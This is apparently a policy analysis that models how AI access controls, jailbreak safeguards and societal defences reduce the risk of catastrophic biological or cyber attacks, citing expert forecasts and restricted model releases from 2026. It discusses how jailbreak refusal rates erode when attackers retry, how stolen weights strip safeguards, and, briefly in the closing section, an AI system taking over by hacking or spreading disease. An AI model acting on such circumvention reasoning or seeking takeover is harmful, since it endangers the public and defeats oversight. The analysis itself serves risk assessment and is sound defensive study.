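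A common-cause failure requires both a cause and a coupling factor that spreads it to several components, according to *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), which concerns the digital control systems of nuclear plants. For an AI model's safeguards, the cause might be a jailbreak, and the coupling factor might be that everyone uses the same model and can copy the prompt. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014) notes that diverse components make these failures less common but never eliminate them.

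The value of f will usually be hard to estimate. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) observes that engineers generally have a lot of information about how often a component fails, but very little about how often several fail together. The same is probably true of defences against attackers. A test can measure how often one person gets past a safeguard, but it takes many tests under different conditions to learn whether everyone might get past it at once.

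Forecasts of the effect of defences leave this question open. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the chance that people cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median forecast was 0.3%, or 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The 1.25% fell to 0.4% if AI companies also guarded against jailbreaks and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

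The remaining 0.4% could come from a small chance that the defences fail for everyone, or from a few people who get past defences that work. Attacks are probably rare enough that a tenfold cut in the number of attackers would remove most of the remaining risk from either source. Even in Righetti's AI coaching scenario, only about one attack is expected every 20 years. The cut would hardly help if attackers were so numerous that one was sure to succeed whenever the defences failed.

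### When a detected attempt closes the route

One attempt can also make later ones less likely to succeed. If the authorities detect a failed attack, they may fix the weakness it relied on, such as a software flaw or a gap in the screening of DNA orders, and so stop everyone who planned to use the same route.

Suppose that actors try one after another. Each attempt succeeds with probability s and leads the authorities to close the route with probability c. Otherwise it fails unnoticed, and the next actor tries. After N attempts, the chance that one has succeeded is

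s/(s+c) × (1 − (1−s−c)^N).

As N grows, this approaches s/(s+c), the chance that a success comes before a detection. If s is 1% and c is 4%, that limit is 20%. The chance is 8.0% with 10 attempts, 19.9% with 100, and 20.0% with 1,000. Cutting attempts from 1,000 to 100 therefore barely reduces the risk, while cutting them from 100 to 10 removes more than half of it.

The limit is this low only if the authorities react before anyone else tries. If 50 more attempts occur while they are closing the route, the limit rises from 20% to 52%. With a tenth as many actors, attempts would come more slowly, so only about five would occur in that time and the limit would be 24%. So even if there are enough attackers to reach the limit, having fewer of them can help by giving the authorities more time to respond.

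There is little evidence about how often detected attempts close a route. Righetti expects society to respond defensively after the first few biological attacks, but he says this in passing, about agents such as anthrax and ricin, and does not estimate how effective the response would be. He also reports reasons to think that many attempts go unnoticed. The United States has had about eight publicly known ricin incidents this century, or one every three years, but some experts told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it. The police may know of cases that the public doesn't, so the authorities could be more likely to notice an attempt than these figures suggest.

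Attackers may also have other routes. Sotos compares biological attacks to the undisclosed software flaws that hackers stockpile, each needing its own fix. If there were a million possible attacks, and each took a year to counter, the danger would last a million years. He adds that defenders have to make and distribute a defence against a disease, perhaps in billions of doses, before the attack takes hold.

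If there are ten separate routes, and each has a 20% chance that someone succeeds before it closes, the chance of at least one success is 89%. Cutting the attempts on each route from 1,000 to 100 barely changes this figure, but cutting them to ten lowers it to 57%.

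## How large a cut in capable actors do AI access controls achieve?

Nobody has measured how many capable attackers AI access controls remove. The tenfold cut used so far is a round number chosen for convenience, and most available estimates suggest it is optimistic.

An access control only stops people who need the restricted system. Let N0 be the number of actors who are capable without it, and N1 the number who would be capable if anyone could use it freely. Let L be the share of the added actors, N1 − N0, who still get the dangerous help despite the control. The number of capable actors left is then

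N0 + L(N1 − N0).

If N0 is 100 and N1 is 10,000, a control that stops 99% of the added actors leaves 199 capable actors, and one that stops all of them leaves 100. The table compares this example with Righetti's scenario, in which AI coaching raises the number of people who could attack with an engineered virus from 89,000 to 981,000.

| Share of added actors stopped | Left out of 10,000 | Size of cut | Left out of 981,000 | Size of cut |
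|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,050 | 2.0-fold | 535,000 | 1.8-fold |
| 90% | 1,090 | 9.2-fold | 178,000 | 5.5-fold |
| 99% | 199 | 50-fold | 98,000 | 10-fold |
| 100% | 100 | 100-fold | 89,000 | 11-fold |

The cut can't be larger than N1/N0, so a tenfold cut is possible only if AI multiplies the number of capable actors by at least ten. In the first example, a tenfold cut requires stopping about 91% of the added actors. In Righetti's scenario it requires stopping 99%, because the people who need no AI already make up almost a tenth of the total.

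The floor also limits how far the overall probability can fall. If each of the 10,000 actors has a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successes, m, is 100. Perfect access controls would lower m to 1, which still leaves a 63% chance of at least one successful attack.

Each additional access control helps less as the number of capable actors approaches N0, the number who are capable without AI. Suppose N0 is 100, AI adds 9,900 more, and three controls each stop 90% of the added actors who reach them. The total falls from 10,000 to 1,090, then to 199, then to 110. The third control cuts the total by less than half, though it is as strict as the other two. Getting below 100 requires measures that also hinder people who don't need AI, such as policing or screening DNA orders.

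The formula leaves out what AI does for people who were already capable. Some respondents to GovAI's survey about computer worms expected the AI capability that creates new attackers to also make highly skilled ones more dangerous. A restriction that denies skilled attackers this help lowers their chance of success, p, without removing them from the count, N, so the change in N can leave out part of the control's benefit.

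### The largest cut a perfect control could make

Published forecasts of risk with and without AI assistance give a rough estimate of the most that access controls could reduce risk. If a perfect control brought risk down to the level forecast without AI assistance, it would cut risk by a factor equal to the ratio of the two forecasts.

| Estimate | Without the added AI capability | With it | Largest possible cut |
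|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, people capable of an attack with an engineered virus | 89,000 | 981,000 | 11-fold |
| Righetti, yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% | 7-fold |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert, chance of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028 | 0.3% | 1.25% | 4-fold |
| GovAI, median expert, chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 | about 12% | 41% | 3.5-fold |
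| GovAI, median superforecaster, same question | about 5% | 15% | 3-fold |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The two worm baselines in the table follow from GovAI's statement that the median forecasts rose 3.5-fold and threefold.

Only Righetti's count of people allows for a tenfold cut. At the probabilities in the expert worm forecast, the chance of a successful attack rises slightly less than proportionally with the number of capable actors, but this makes little difference. If attacks are independent, a 41% chance implies 0.53 expected successes and a 12% chance implies 0.12, so even a perfect control would lower the expected number only about fourfold.

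These ceilings depend on how capable the AI is assumed to be. In GovAI's scenario, AI makes a quarter of moderately skilled hackers capable, and in the biological scenario, it enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. If a system enabled all 220 million people in Righetti's starting population to complete every step of an attack, there would be nearly 2,500 times as many capable people as there are now. A control on such a system could in principle cut N by that factor.

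N0 is also very uncertain. Righetti's reviewers typically gave tenfold ranges for the number of capable people. If the true figure is between 28,000 and 280,000 and AI adds 892,000 people, the largest possible cut is 33-fold at the low end of that range and fourfold at the high end. No census of capable people exists to narrow the range, and N1 is hypothetical by definition.

### What experts expect from different release policies

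GovAI also asked its respondents how a developer's release policy would change the chance of a $10 billion worm attack if AI had reached the capability in its scenario. Each wave of the survey included only 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters. The survey began in 2025, before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking skills than its predecessors.

The comparison case was a developer that publishes the model's weights with no safeguards at all. GovAI set two restrictive policies against it.

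Under safeguarded access, customers can use the model only through the developer's servers. The developer trains the model to refuse requests to find vulnerabilities or write exploits, and adds protection against jailbreaks. The developer's security can stop an individual hacker who makes a moderate effort to steal the weights.

Under the head-start policy, the public gets a safeguarded version of the model for four months, while vetted defenders use the model without refusals. These defenders include Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three organisations whose outside researchers hunt for software flaws. After four months, the developer publishes the weights without safeguards.

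The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both policies would lower the risk compared with open release. But respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected only a small effect.

Their reasons suggest that L differs greatly between types of attacker. They generally expected safeguarded access to hinder the least skilled hackers most, because sophisticated groups could get past the protections. A policy might therefore stop 95% of the added actors and still admit the most dangerous ones. This matters less if those groups were already capable without the model, because they would then be part of N0, which access controls don't reduce.

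Many respondents worried that a sophisticated group would steal the weights, remove the safeguards and sell exploits as a service. One such theft could raise L for amateurs from nearly zero to nearly one. A leak in 2017 had a similar effect, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in the WannaCry and NotPetya worms, which GovAI estimates caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively.

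But the leak did not lead to hundreds of disasters. GovAI counts no other data-damaging worm since 2009 that cost $1 billion or more, and it attributes the recent major worm attacks to states. Anyone could download the exploits, but few people were both able and willing to use them to cause a catastrophe before users installed the fixes. A large rise in access therefore doesn't imply an equally large rise in N.

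Respondents also doubted the head-start policy. Several thought four months was too short for defenders to deal with so many flaws, and some argued that the eventual open release would cancel much of the benefit. In the formula, this policy keeps L low for four months and then sets it to one.

### Biological risk with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the effect of a package of safeguards. The package included jailbreak protection, DNA screening, and a requirement that developers keep the weights of the most advanced models private.

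With this package, the median expert's forecast falls from 1.25% to 0.4%, a threefold cut in the total risk. This removes 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about 89%, so L would be roughly 10% if it were measured in risk instead of people. The subtraction is approximate because the difference between two medians need not match the reduction that any particular expert expected.

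The institute also asked about a milder scenario, in which AI enabled 10% of non-experts, rather than half, to make influenza. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts expected the package to bring the risk back close to the baseline in both scenarios, even though one had five times as many newly capable people as the other.

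Access controls account for only part of the threefold cut. The package also includes DNA screening, which lowers N0 because it hinders even someone who learned to make viruses at university and never consults an AI model. The survey's medians for the package don't show how much closed weights and jailbreak protection would achieve without screening. The baseline is the experts' unconditional forecast for 2028, so it may already include some help from AI, and a perfect control might push the risk below 0.3%.

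The capability assumptions may also be out of date. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI had several abilities at once, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the study, reports that research with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio indicated that AI already had some of these abilities.

### The restricted releases of 2026

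In 2026, developers began to limit access to their strongest models for cyber attack and defence. In early April, Anthropic gave roughly 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join once they met its security requirements. Many of the new organisations run power, water, healthcare or communications systems, or maintain software that others rely on.

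The two hundred organisations with access are a tiny share of those that would use an unrestricted model, but their number is not an estimate of N, because most are defenders and each may have thousands of employees. N depends on how many would-be attackers get the same help through a dishonest insider, a stolen account, a leak or a rival model, and Anthropic has not published that figure.

The number of authorised users will probably also grow. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need advanced cyber capabilities. Even if only one in 1,000 users let an attacker in, 200,000 users would provide an average of 200 routes around the control, compared with 0.2 for 200 users.

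On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Later that month it released Fable, a version of Mythos with strong cyber safeguards, to the public. The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models under export controls, which it later lifted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two newer versions, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, that share one underlying model. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, while the public version, Fable 5.2, blocks or limits work in risky areas. Anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards can therefore use much of what the vetting protects, so L depends on both the safeguards and who passes the vetting.

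OpenAI similarly divided access to GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI judged that the model, given suitable tools and access, could discover new flaws in a wide range of hardened systems and write exploits for them without step-by-step human help. OpenAI released the model widely, but initially offered its advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme. OpenAI declined to name them and did not say how many there were.

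That programme, called Daybreak, now has two levels. The lower level, Daybreak Blue, relaxes refusals on some models but not on Astra, and individuals can apply for it if they verify their identity and use a hardware security key. The higher level, Daybreak Red, relaxes refusals on Astra, but OpenAI ordinarily grants it only to approved businesses and other organisations.

Restricted versions of a model can be far more willing to help with cyberattack tasks than public ones. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) tested how often models would help with advanced tasks such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0% of these requests. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. Restricting access therefore does withhold help with these tasks, at least from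 people who ask plainly.

Attackers who try to get round the refusals do better. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are per request, and an attacker can make many requests, so the 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse shouldn't be taken as L or as evidence for a tenfold cut. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of success, 59% of attackers would get an answer within ten tries and 93% within 30.

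On the other hand, an attack may need many forbidden answers in a row. OpenAI also runs separate classifiers (programs that look for misuse) and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high risk, so a persistent attacker might lose access before succeeding. The true L could therefore be well above or well below 8.5%. Measuring it would require following realistic attackers through a whole project, with and without the restrictions, and counting how many ended up capable.

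### How soon open-weight models catch up

Restricting one company's model doesn't help much against people who can download an equally good open-weight model and remove its safeguards. As open-weight models improve, people who once needed a restricted system to carry out an attack no longer need it. They then count toward N0, so access controls can't reduce the number of capable actors as far.

The delay is currently a few months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October 2025, it had estimated the lag at around three months. The average gap in the May 2026 analysis was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

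The lag may be somewhat longer for cyber tasks. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on narrow cyber tasks and matched Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on longer attacks in simulated networks. AISI concluded in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months in its earlier evaluations. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

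A newer estimate doesn't show the gap closing further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a finding from 16 October 2026 that GLM-5.3 scored about as well on its cyber index as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Tests that developers can see may also make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones.

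If the lag stays at six to seven months, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear around October or November 2026. It could take longer, since AISI counted Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse.

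Weaker models can already help with parts of an attack. Software makers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers a clue to the flaw. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. People whom Anthropic and OpenAI turn away can therefore still get some of this help elsewhere.

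An access control only delays the rise in N if open-weight models later offer the help it blocks. If a restriction completely blocked the AI help in Righetti's coaching scenario for six months, the chance of at least one engineered epidemic over ten years would fall only from 9.6% to 9.2%. It would fall to 5.6% if the restriction held for five years, and to 1.5% if it held for all ten. The six-month figure is only illustrative, because AISI's estimate covers cyber tasks and the lag for biological tasks may differ.

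A given delay reduces the number of capable actors more when that number is growing quickly. If the number doubles every two years, as Shovelain and Turchin assume, a six-month delay keeps it about 16% lower at any given time. The number would have to double about every eight weeks for the same delay to cut it tenfold.

The threefold cut in the biological forecasts assumes a package of safeguards that required all frontier models to be proprietary, which rules out this problem by assumption. Anthropic and OpenAI can't impose that condition on Z.ai, so their restrictions can keep the number of capable actors down only while no downloadable model offers the same help.

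## Does saturation favour defence over limiting access?

Restricting access to a dangerous capability can seem pointless if anyone will be able to download it within months. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (2025) argues that export controls and ethical pledges can't keep up with a technology that is so easy to copy, and that the United States also needs AI systems that detect and stop attacks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) observes that controlling what AI developers build and release gets harder as the number of developers grows. It recommends "societal adaptation", which means reducing the harm expected when a given capability has spread to a given extent.

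Both propose defence as an addition to controls. A stronger argument would be that defence should replace controls, because many actors will be capable of a catastrophic attack whatever governments do, and a leaky control then hardly lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. The point about leaky controls is correct near saturation, but it also applies to leaky defences.

### Defence saturates too

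When each actor has only a small chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack, the overall probability depends only on the number of actors multiplied by that chance, so a tenfold cut in either has about the same effect. For example, if 3,000 actors each have a 1% chance, cutting that chance to 0.1% lowers the overall probability about as much as cutting the number of actors to 300.

| | Actors (N) | Each actor's chance (p) | Expected successes (m) | Overall probability |
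|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 3,000 | 1% | 30 | about 100% |
| A tenth as many actors | 300 | 1% | 3 | 95% |
| Defences that stop nine in ten successes | 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 | 95% |
| Both | 300 | 0.1% | 0.3 | 26% |

Anyone who dismisses the access control because 95% is close to 100% has to dismiss the defence for the same reason.

Some measures can count as a cut in either N or p, depending on how N is defined. Righetti counts people as capable of a biological attack only if they could get past the screening of DNA orders, so stricter screening lowers his N. If N were everyone who could do the laboratory work, stricter screening would lower p instead. It would prevent the same number of attacks under either definition, so an argument that favours cuts in p over equal cuts in N would count for or against DNA screening depending on the definition used.

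The symmetry fails when p, each actor's chance of success, is large. If ten actors are each certain to succeed, removing nine of them still leaves a certain attack, while lowering each one's chance to 10% leaves a 65% chance of at least one successful attack. Saturation therefore favours defence only when attackers almost never fail.

Saturation also doesn't affect how best to divide a budget between defence and limiting access, which depends on what each measure costs and achieves. Suppose the first billion dollars spent on either measure divides m by 10, and a second billion spent on the same measure divides it by only 3. Spending both billions on one measure divides m by 30, while splitting them divides it by 100. If m starts at 30, splitting the money leaves an overall probability of 26% instead of 63%. If m starts at 0.3, it leaves 0.3% instead of 1%. The split is better in both cases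 because the overall probability always falls when m does. How close the world is to saturation may still determine whether the two billion dollars are worth spending at all.

### When the two measures help each other

The table shows the effect of a tenfold cut in N, a tenfold cut in p, or both.

| Expected successes before (m) | Overall probability before | After either cut | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
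| 0.1 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 30 | about 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 300 | about 100% | about 100% | 95% |

If m is 30, either cut alone lowers the probability of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points, but the two together lower it by 74. A government that judged each cut alone might cancel both as nearly worthless, which would raise the probability from 26% to near certainty.

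In the proportional range, by contrast, whichever measure comes first provides most of the possible reduction in probability. If m is 0.1, the first tenfold cut lowers the probability by 8.5 points, leaving only 1 point for the other measure to reduce. A government that can afford only one measure therefore loses much less by dropping the other than it would near saturation.

When m is about 7.7, each cut lowers the probability by the same number of points. Above that, the second cut lowers it by more than the first. Saturation is therefore a reason to combine access controls with defence, if together they can bring m down to around 1.

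These calculations assume that neither measure affects the other, but restricting access to a model can also keep it from people who would use it for defence. If a restriction cuts the number of attackers tenfold but leaves software so poorly protected that each remaining attacker is twice as likely to succeed, m falls only fivefold. If m starts at 3, the overall probability of a catastrophic attack is then 45% instead of 26%.

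### What would favour defence

The case for putting defence first needs a further premise, such as that defence can reduce the risk more than access controls can. The forecasts with and without AI assistance suggest that even a perfect access control would cut the risk only about three- to sevenfold, because it wouldn't stop people who are capable without AI. Defence works against them too, so it doesn't have the same limit. If better defences could lower p a thousandfold, an m of 30 would become 0.03 and the overall probability would be 3%.

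It is hard to know whether defences can do that, because attackers often choose their targets. A tenfold improvement at the best-protected companies may hardly lower p if the attacker could achieve the same goal by attacking a poorly protected hospital or power company.

Defence would also have an advantage if all attacks faced the same barrier, because the overall probability could then be no higher than the chance that the barrier fails. Suppose m is 30 and a defence lets through, on average, 10% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, or three attacks. If each attack has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the overall probability is 95%. If the defence instead has a 90% chance of stopping every attack and a 10% chance of stopping none, the overall probability is 10%.

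But access controls can also work this way. If the only route to a capability is one company's model, and there is a 10% chance that thieves steal the weights and publish them, the overall chance of a catastrophic attack is again capped at 10%, because either all outsiders get the capability or none do. So the argument favours whichever measure, defence or access control, comes closest to being a barrier that all attackers share.

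Defence's most distinctive advantage is that it can lower the harm each attack does. Suppose the first successful attack kills 100,000 people and prompts a response that prevents any more deaths. If m is 30, a tenfold cut in N or p lowers expected deaths only from about 100,000 to 95,000. Vaccines or backup systems that save nine in ten of the victims lower expected deaths to 10,000, even though an attack is just as likely as before. If every successful attack instead kills 100,000 people, a tenfold cut in N, p or deaths per attack saves the same number of lives.

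This advantage disappears if the harm is the end of civilisation, because defence cannot make that harm nine tenths smaller. A society could become robust enough to survive nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have ended it, but this only cuts the chance that each attack ends civilisation tenfold. If m is 30, the chance that civilisation ends is still 95%.

### Nonproliferation and its critics

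In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (the founder of Scale AI) argued for limiting access. They want governments to track advanced chips and developers to guard the weights of models that people could misuse. They also want safeguards that make models less likely to help attackers. These measures are aimed at terrorists and other malicious groups, and they propose a separate system of deterrence for rival great powers. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner opposes limiting access and calls their paper an unusually clear statement of the case for it.

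Toner describes the usual reasoning behind this view. Advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new bioweapons. Enough people would like to do so that we should expect attempts. Society can't reliably stop them at present, and a single success could kill thousands or millions. Nonproliferation is therefore the only way to manage the danger. On these assumptions, p is substantial for a malicious group that gets access, and even one success would be unacceptable, so N must be reduced. The reasoning doesn't include a figure for N or p, so we can't use it to judge whether an imperfect control would be enough.

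Toner accepts all of this except the conclusion. She distinguishes policies about the most advanced AI at any given time from policies about a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox in a garage. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but matching a given level of performance rapidly gets cheaper. A task that requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

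Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, governments could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive while stopping fewer people. So even if nonproliferation works at first, she expects N to rise later whatever governments do.

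The best reply on behalf of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang is that there may be no adequate defence. Bostrom points out that a vulnerability closes when new technology makes it affordable to prevent unacceptable damage, but notes that this may never be possible for nuclear weapons. If an attack can't be stopped or survived, defence can't reduce p or the harm, and an access control that leaks is still better than nothing. Toner's evidence that capabilities get cheaper doesn't undermine this argument, because cheaper capabilities make attacks more common but no easier to defend against.

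A control can also be useful even if determined people can get round it. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether gating one provider controls a capability, or only determines who can use it easily and who has to find another way. The difference may be small if finding another way takes much longer. Righetti roughly estimates that only 8% of people who try for a month would last a year. If losing access to a model turned a one-month project into a twelve-month one, that alone could cut the number of serious attackers about twelvefold, though it would do little to stop a patient and well-funded group.

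### Using the delay

Toner instead proposes treating the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For example, she suggests that governments could prepare for cyberattacks by helping infrastructure companies rework their security and by getting AI-based defensive tools into widely used software before attackers have equally good models. To prepare for biological attacks, they could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, monitor for disease and develop vaccines that work against many strains. She says she is not an expert in either field and these are only sketches.

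She favours limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, including keeping new frontier models private for months or years. So she argues that a leaky control can still be useful, depending on what defenders do with the time it gives them.

A simple model shows how much that matters. Suppose m would be 3 over all future years if a capability spread immediately, which gives a 95% overall probability of a catastrophic attack. Suppose also that defences improve steadily, so that p halves at regular intervals, and that nobody can attack until the capability spreads. A six-month delay then has the following effect.

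| How fast defences improve | Expected successes (m) after a six-month delay | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all during the delay | 3 | 95% |
| p halves every year | 2.1 | 88% |
| p halves every two months | 0.4 | 31% |

A six-month delay therefore helps much more with software that companies can fix in weeks than with hospitals that take years to replace old equipment. Developing vaccines and building stockpiles may also take longer than six months.

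Toner recognises this problem. She says the buffer could be too short or the adaptations too hard, and that a new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. She would be pessimistic if several new threats arrived within a few years. She gives no estimate of N, of p or of how quickly defences could improve, so her post doesn't establish that adaptation would be fast enough. She still thinks adaptation is a better focus than trying to block access indefinitely.

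She also thinks the disagreement is partly about words. When she presses people who call for nonproliferation, many say they want developers to delay open releases by a year or two, stop China from stealing frontier models and give defenders time to prepare, which is close to her own position. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, however, explicitly want to prevent access indefinitely.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's trusted-access programme already combine restriction with defence, and Just Security describes both as attempts to give defenders a head start. It also reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Defenders would still have a head start over most attackers if the group kept the access to itself, but they would lose it if the group passed the capability on to everyone.

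The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep models away from bad actors could draw money and political attention away from upgrading cyber infrastructure. If so, a restriction could delay attackers while leaving defenders less able to use the extra time. The restriction may cost governments little money, since the developer carries it out, but political attention is harder to replace.

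### Resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general case against nonproliferation in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. An attacker who wants to trick a company's employee might ask the model to collect public information and then write a persuasive email, but a marketing department could make the same requests. They conclude that safeguards inside the model will be too strict for honest users or too weak to stop attackers, so the main defences should be elsewhere, such as in email filters, browsers and operating systems. For bioweapons, they would focus on screening and on the purchase of materials.

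They also expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because organisations can search their own systems for flaws and fix them first. Google, for example, has added language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed a program many unusual inputs to make it fail. A restriction that denies defenders such tools while determined attackers train their own could raise p by more than it lowers N.

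Narayanan and Kapoor do not put numbers on N, p or the harm, and they object in principle to basing policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and forecasters' judgements often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the main assumptions behind them were wrong. Defences against known kinds of attack meet that standard fairly well, since they are useful whether or not an attacker uses AI.

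This is a good reason to invest in defence under uncertainty, but it doesn't support their further claim that nonproliferation makes AI risks worse in the long run. That claim compares the danger under two policies, so it requires at least a rough judgement that the rise in p or in the harm per attack would outweigh the fall in N. Someone who thinks such estimates have no basis can't be confident in the claim.

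One of their main reasons is that nonproliferation depends on single points of failure. If a thief leaks a model's weights or the safeguards stop working, the protection disappears for everyone at once. That would make the damage worse in the year it happened. But for a given average number of successful attacks, the chance of avoiding any attack at all is higher when the attacks are concentrated in a few bad cases, as the example with a 95% and a 10% chance showed. Their objection is stronger over long periods, because a control with a 10% chance of failing each year has a 65% chance of failing within a decade.

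In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson challenged Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the risks. He agreed that AI is changing the labour market slowly, but argued that it is an abnormal technology because new dangers can emerge that even its developers did not expect. He thought this justified extraordinary regulation, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that restrictions would gain a few months at most. For a longer delay, governments would have to control open-weight models and even paid access to capable ones, and tighten the rules as AI advanced. Nuclear nonproliferation was also enormously costly, but it worked with a physical bottleneck, because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no equally hard bottleneck.

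Kapoor and Narayanan offer the history of computer security as evidence that defence can work. Automated tools have been able to find software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and many are free to download. Defenders adopted them widely and had deeper access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Those attacks were expensive but survivable, so defenders had time to catch up afterwards. This history is less reassuring when a single successful attack could kill millions.

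They also concede two points that matter for the choice between limiting access and strengthening defence. First, restricting advanced systems might help in the short run, and voluntary tests before release could give defenders more time to prepare. Second, governments have so far underinvested in resilience, which requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies. They think governments should get better at this, but if governments don't, p will stay where it is and imperfect access control may be the only measure that lowers m. Thompson's position is therefore strongest if his opponents are right to have a low opinion of the US government's ability to carry out their plan.

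Kapoor and Narayanan answer that relying on nonproliferation makes the damage greater "when the dam eventually breaks". This is plausible if nonproliferation makes defenders less careful, or if the restricted capabilities keep growing during the delay. If defenders use the delay well, it reduces the damage, as in the table of six-month delays.

### Defensive acceleration

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, favours defence for a different reason: he distrusts central control because the people in charge can be dangerous themselves. He wants to speed up technologies that are better for protection than for destruction and that don't concentrate power. Safety rules usually exempt the military, for example, and he thinks militaries are the actors most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI. Access controls run by a government may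 therefore remove thousands of weak actors from N while leaving the most dangerous ones in place.

To illustrate defence against disease, he imagines a pandemic in 2042. Filters clean the air in most buildings, and people carry testers that can recognise the new virus within a day of its identification. About 60% of people wear masks when their tester detects the virus and stay at home if they are infected. That is enough to push the average number of people each infected person infects below 1, and the outbreak disappears within two months.

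A defence of this kind can reduce the harm from an attack far more than it reduces transmission. In the standard epidemic model, which assumes everyone mixes evenly, a virus with a transmission rate of 1.2 eventually infects about 31% of the population. Cutting that rate by a third, to 0.8, limits the outbreak to an average of five cases for each person infected at the start. If 30 attackers each infected 100 people, they would cause about 15,000 cases instead of billions. Defence could then prevent a catastrophe even when attacks are certain to succeed. But if the rate starts at 3, cutting it by a third leaves it at 2, and the virus still infects about 80% of people instead of 94%. Partial measures against a very contagious virus can therefore look nearly useless until together they bring the rate below 1.

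Buterin doesn't estimate how many attackers there might be (N) or how likely each is to succeed (p). Much of his concern is about an AI system that takes over by hacking computers, releasing a plague or manipulating people. Against a single attacker of that kind, better defences still lower p, but reducing N helps only if it prevents everyone from building the system.

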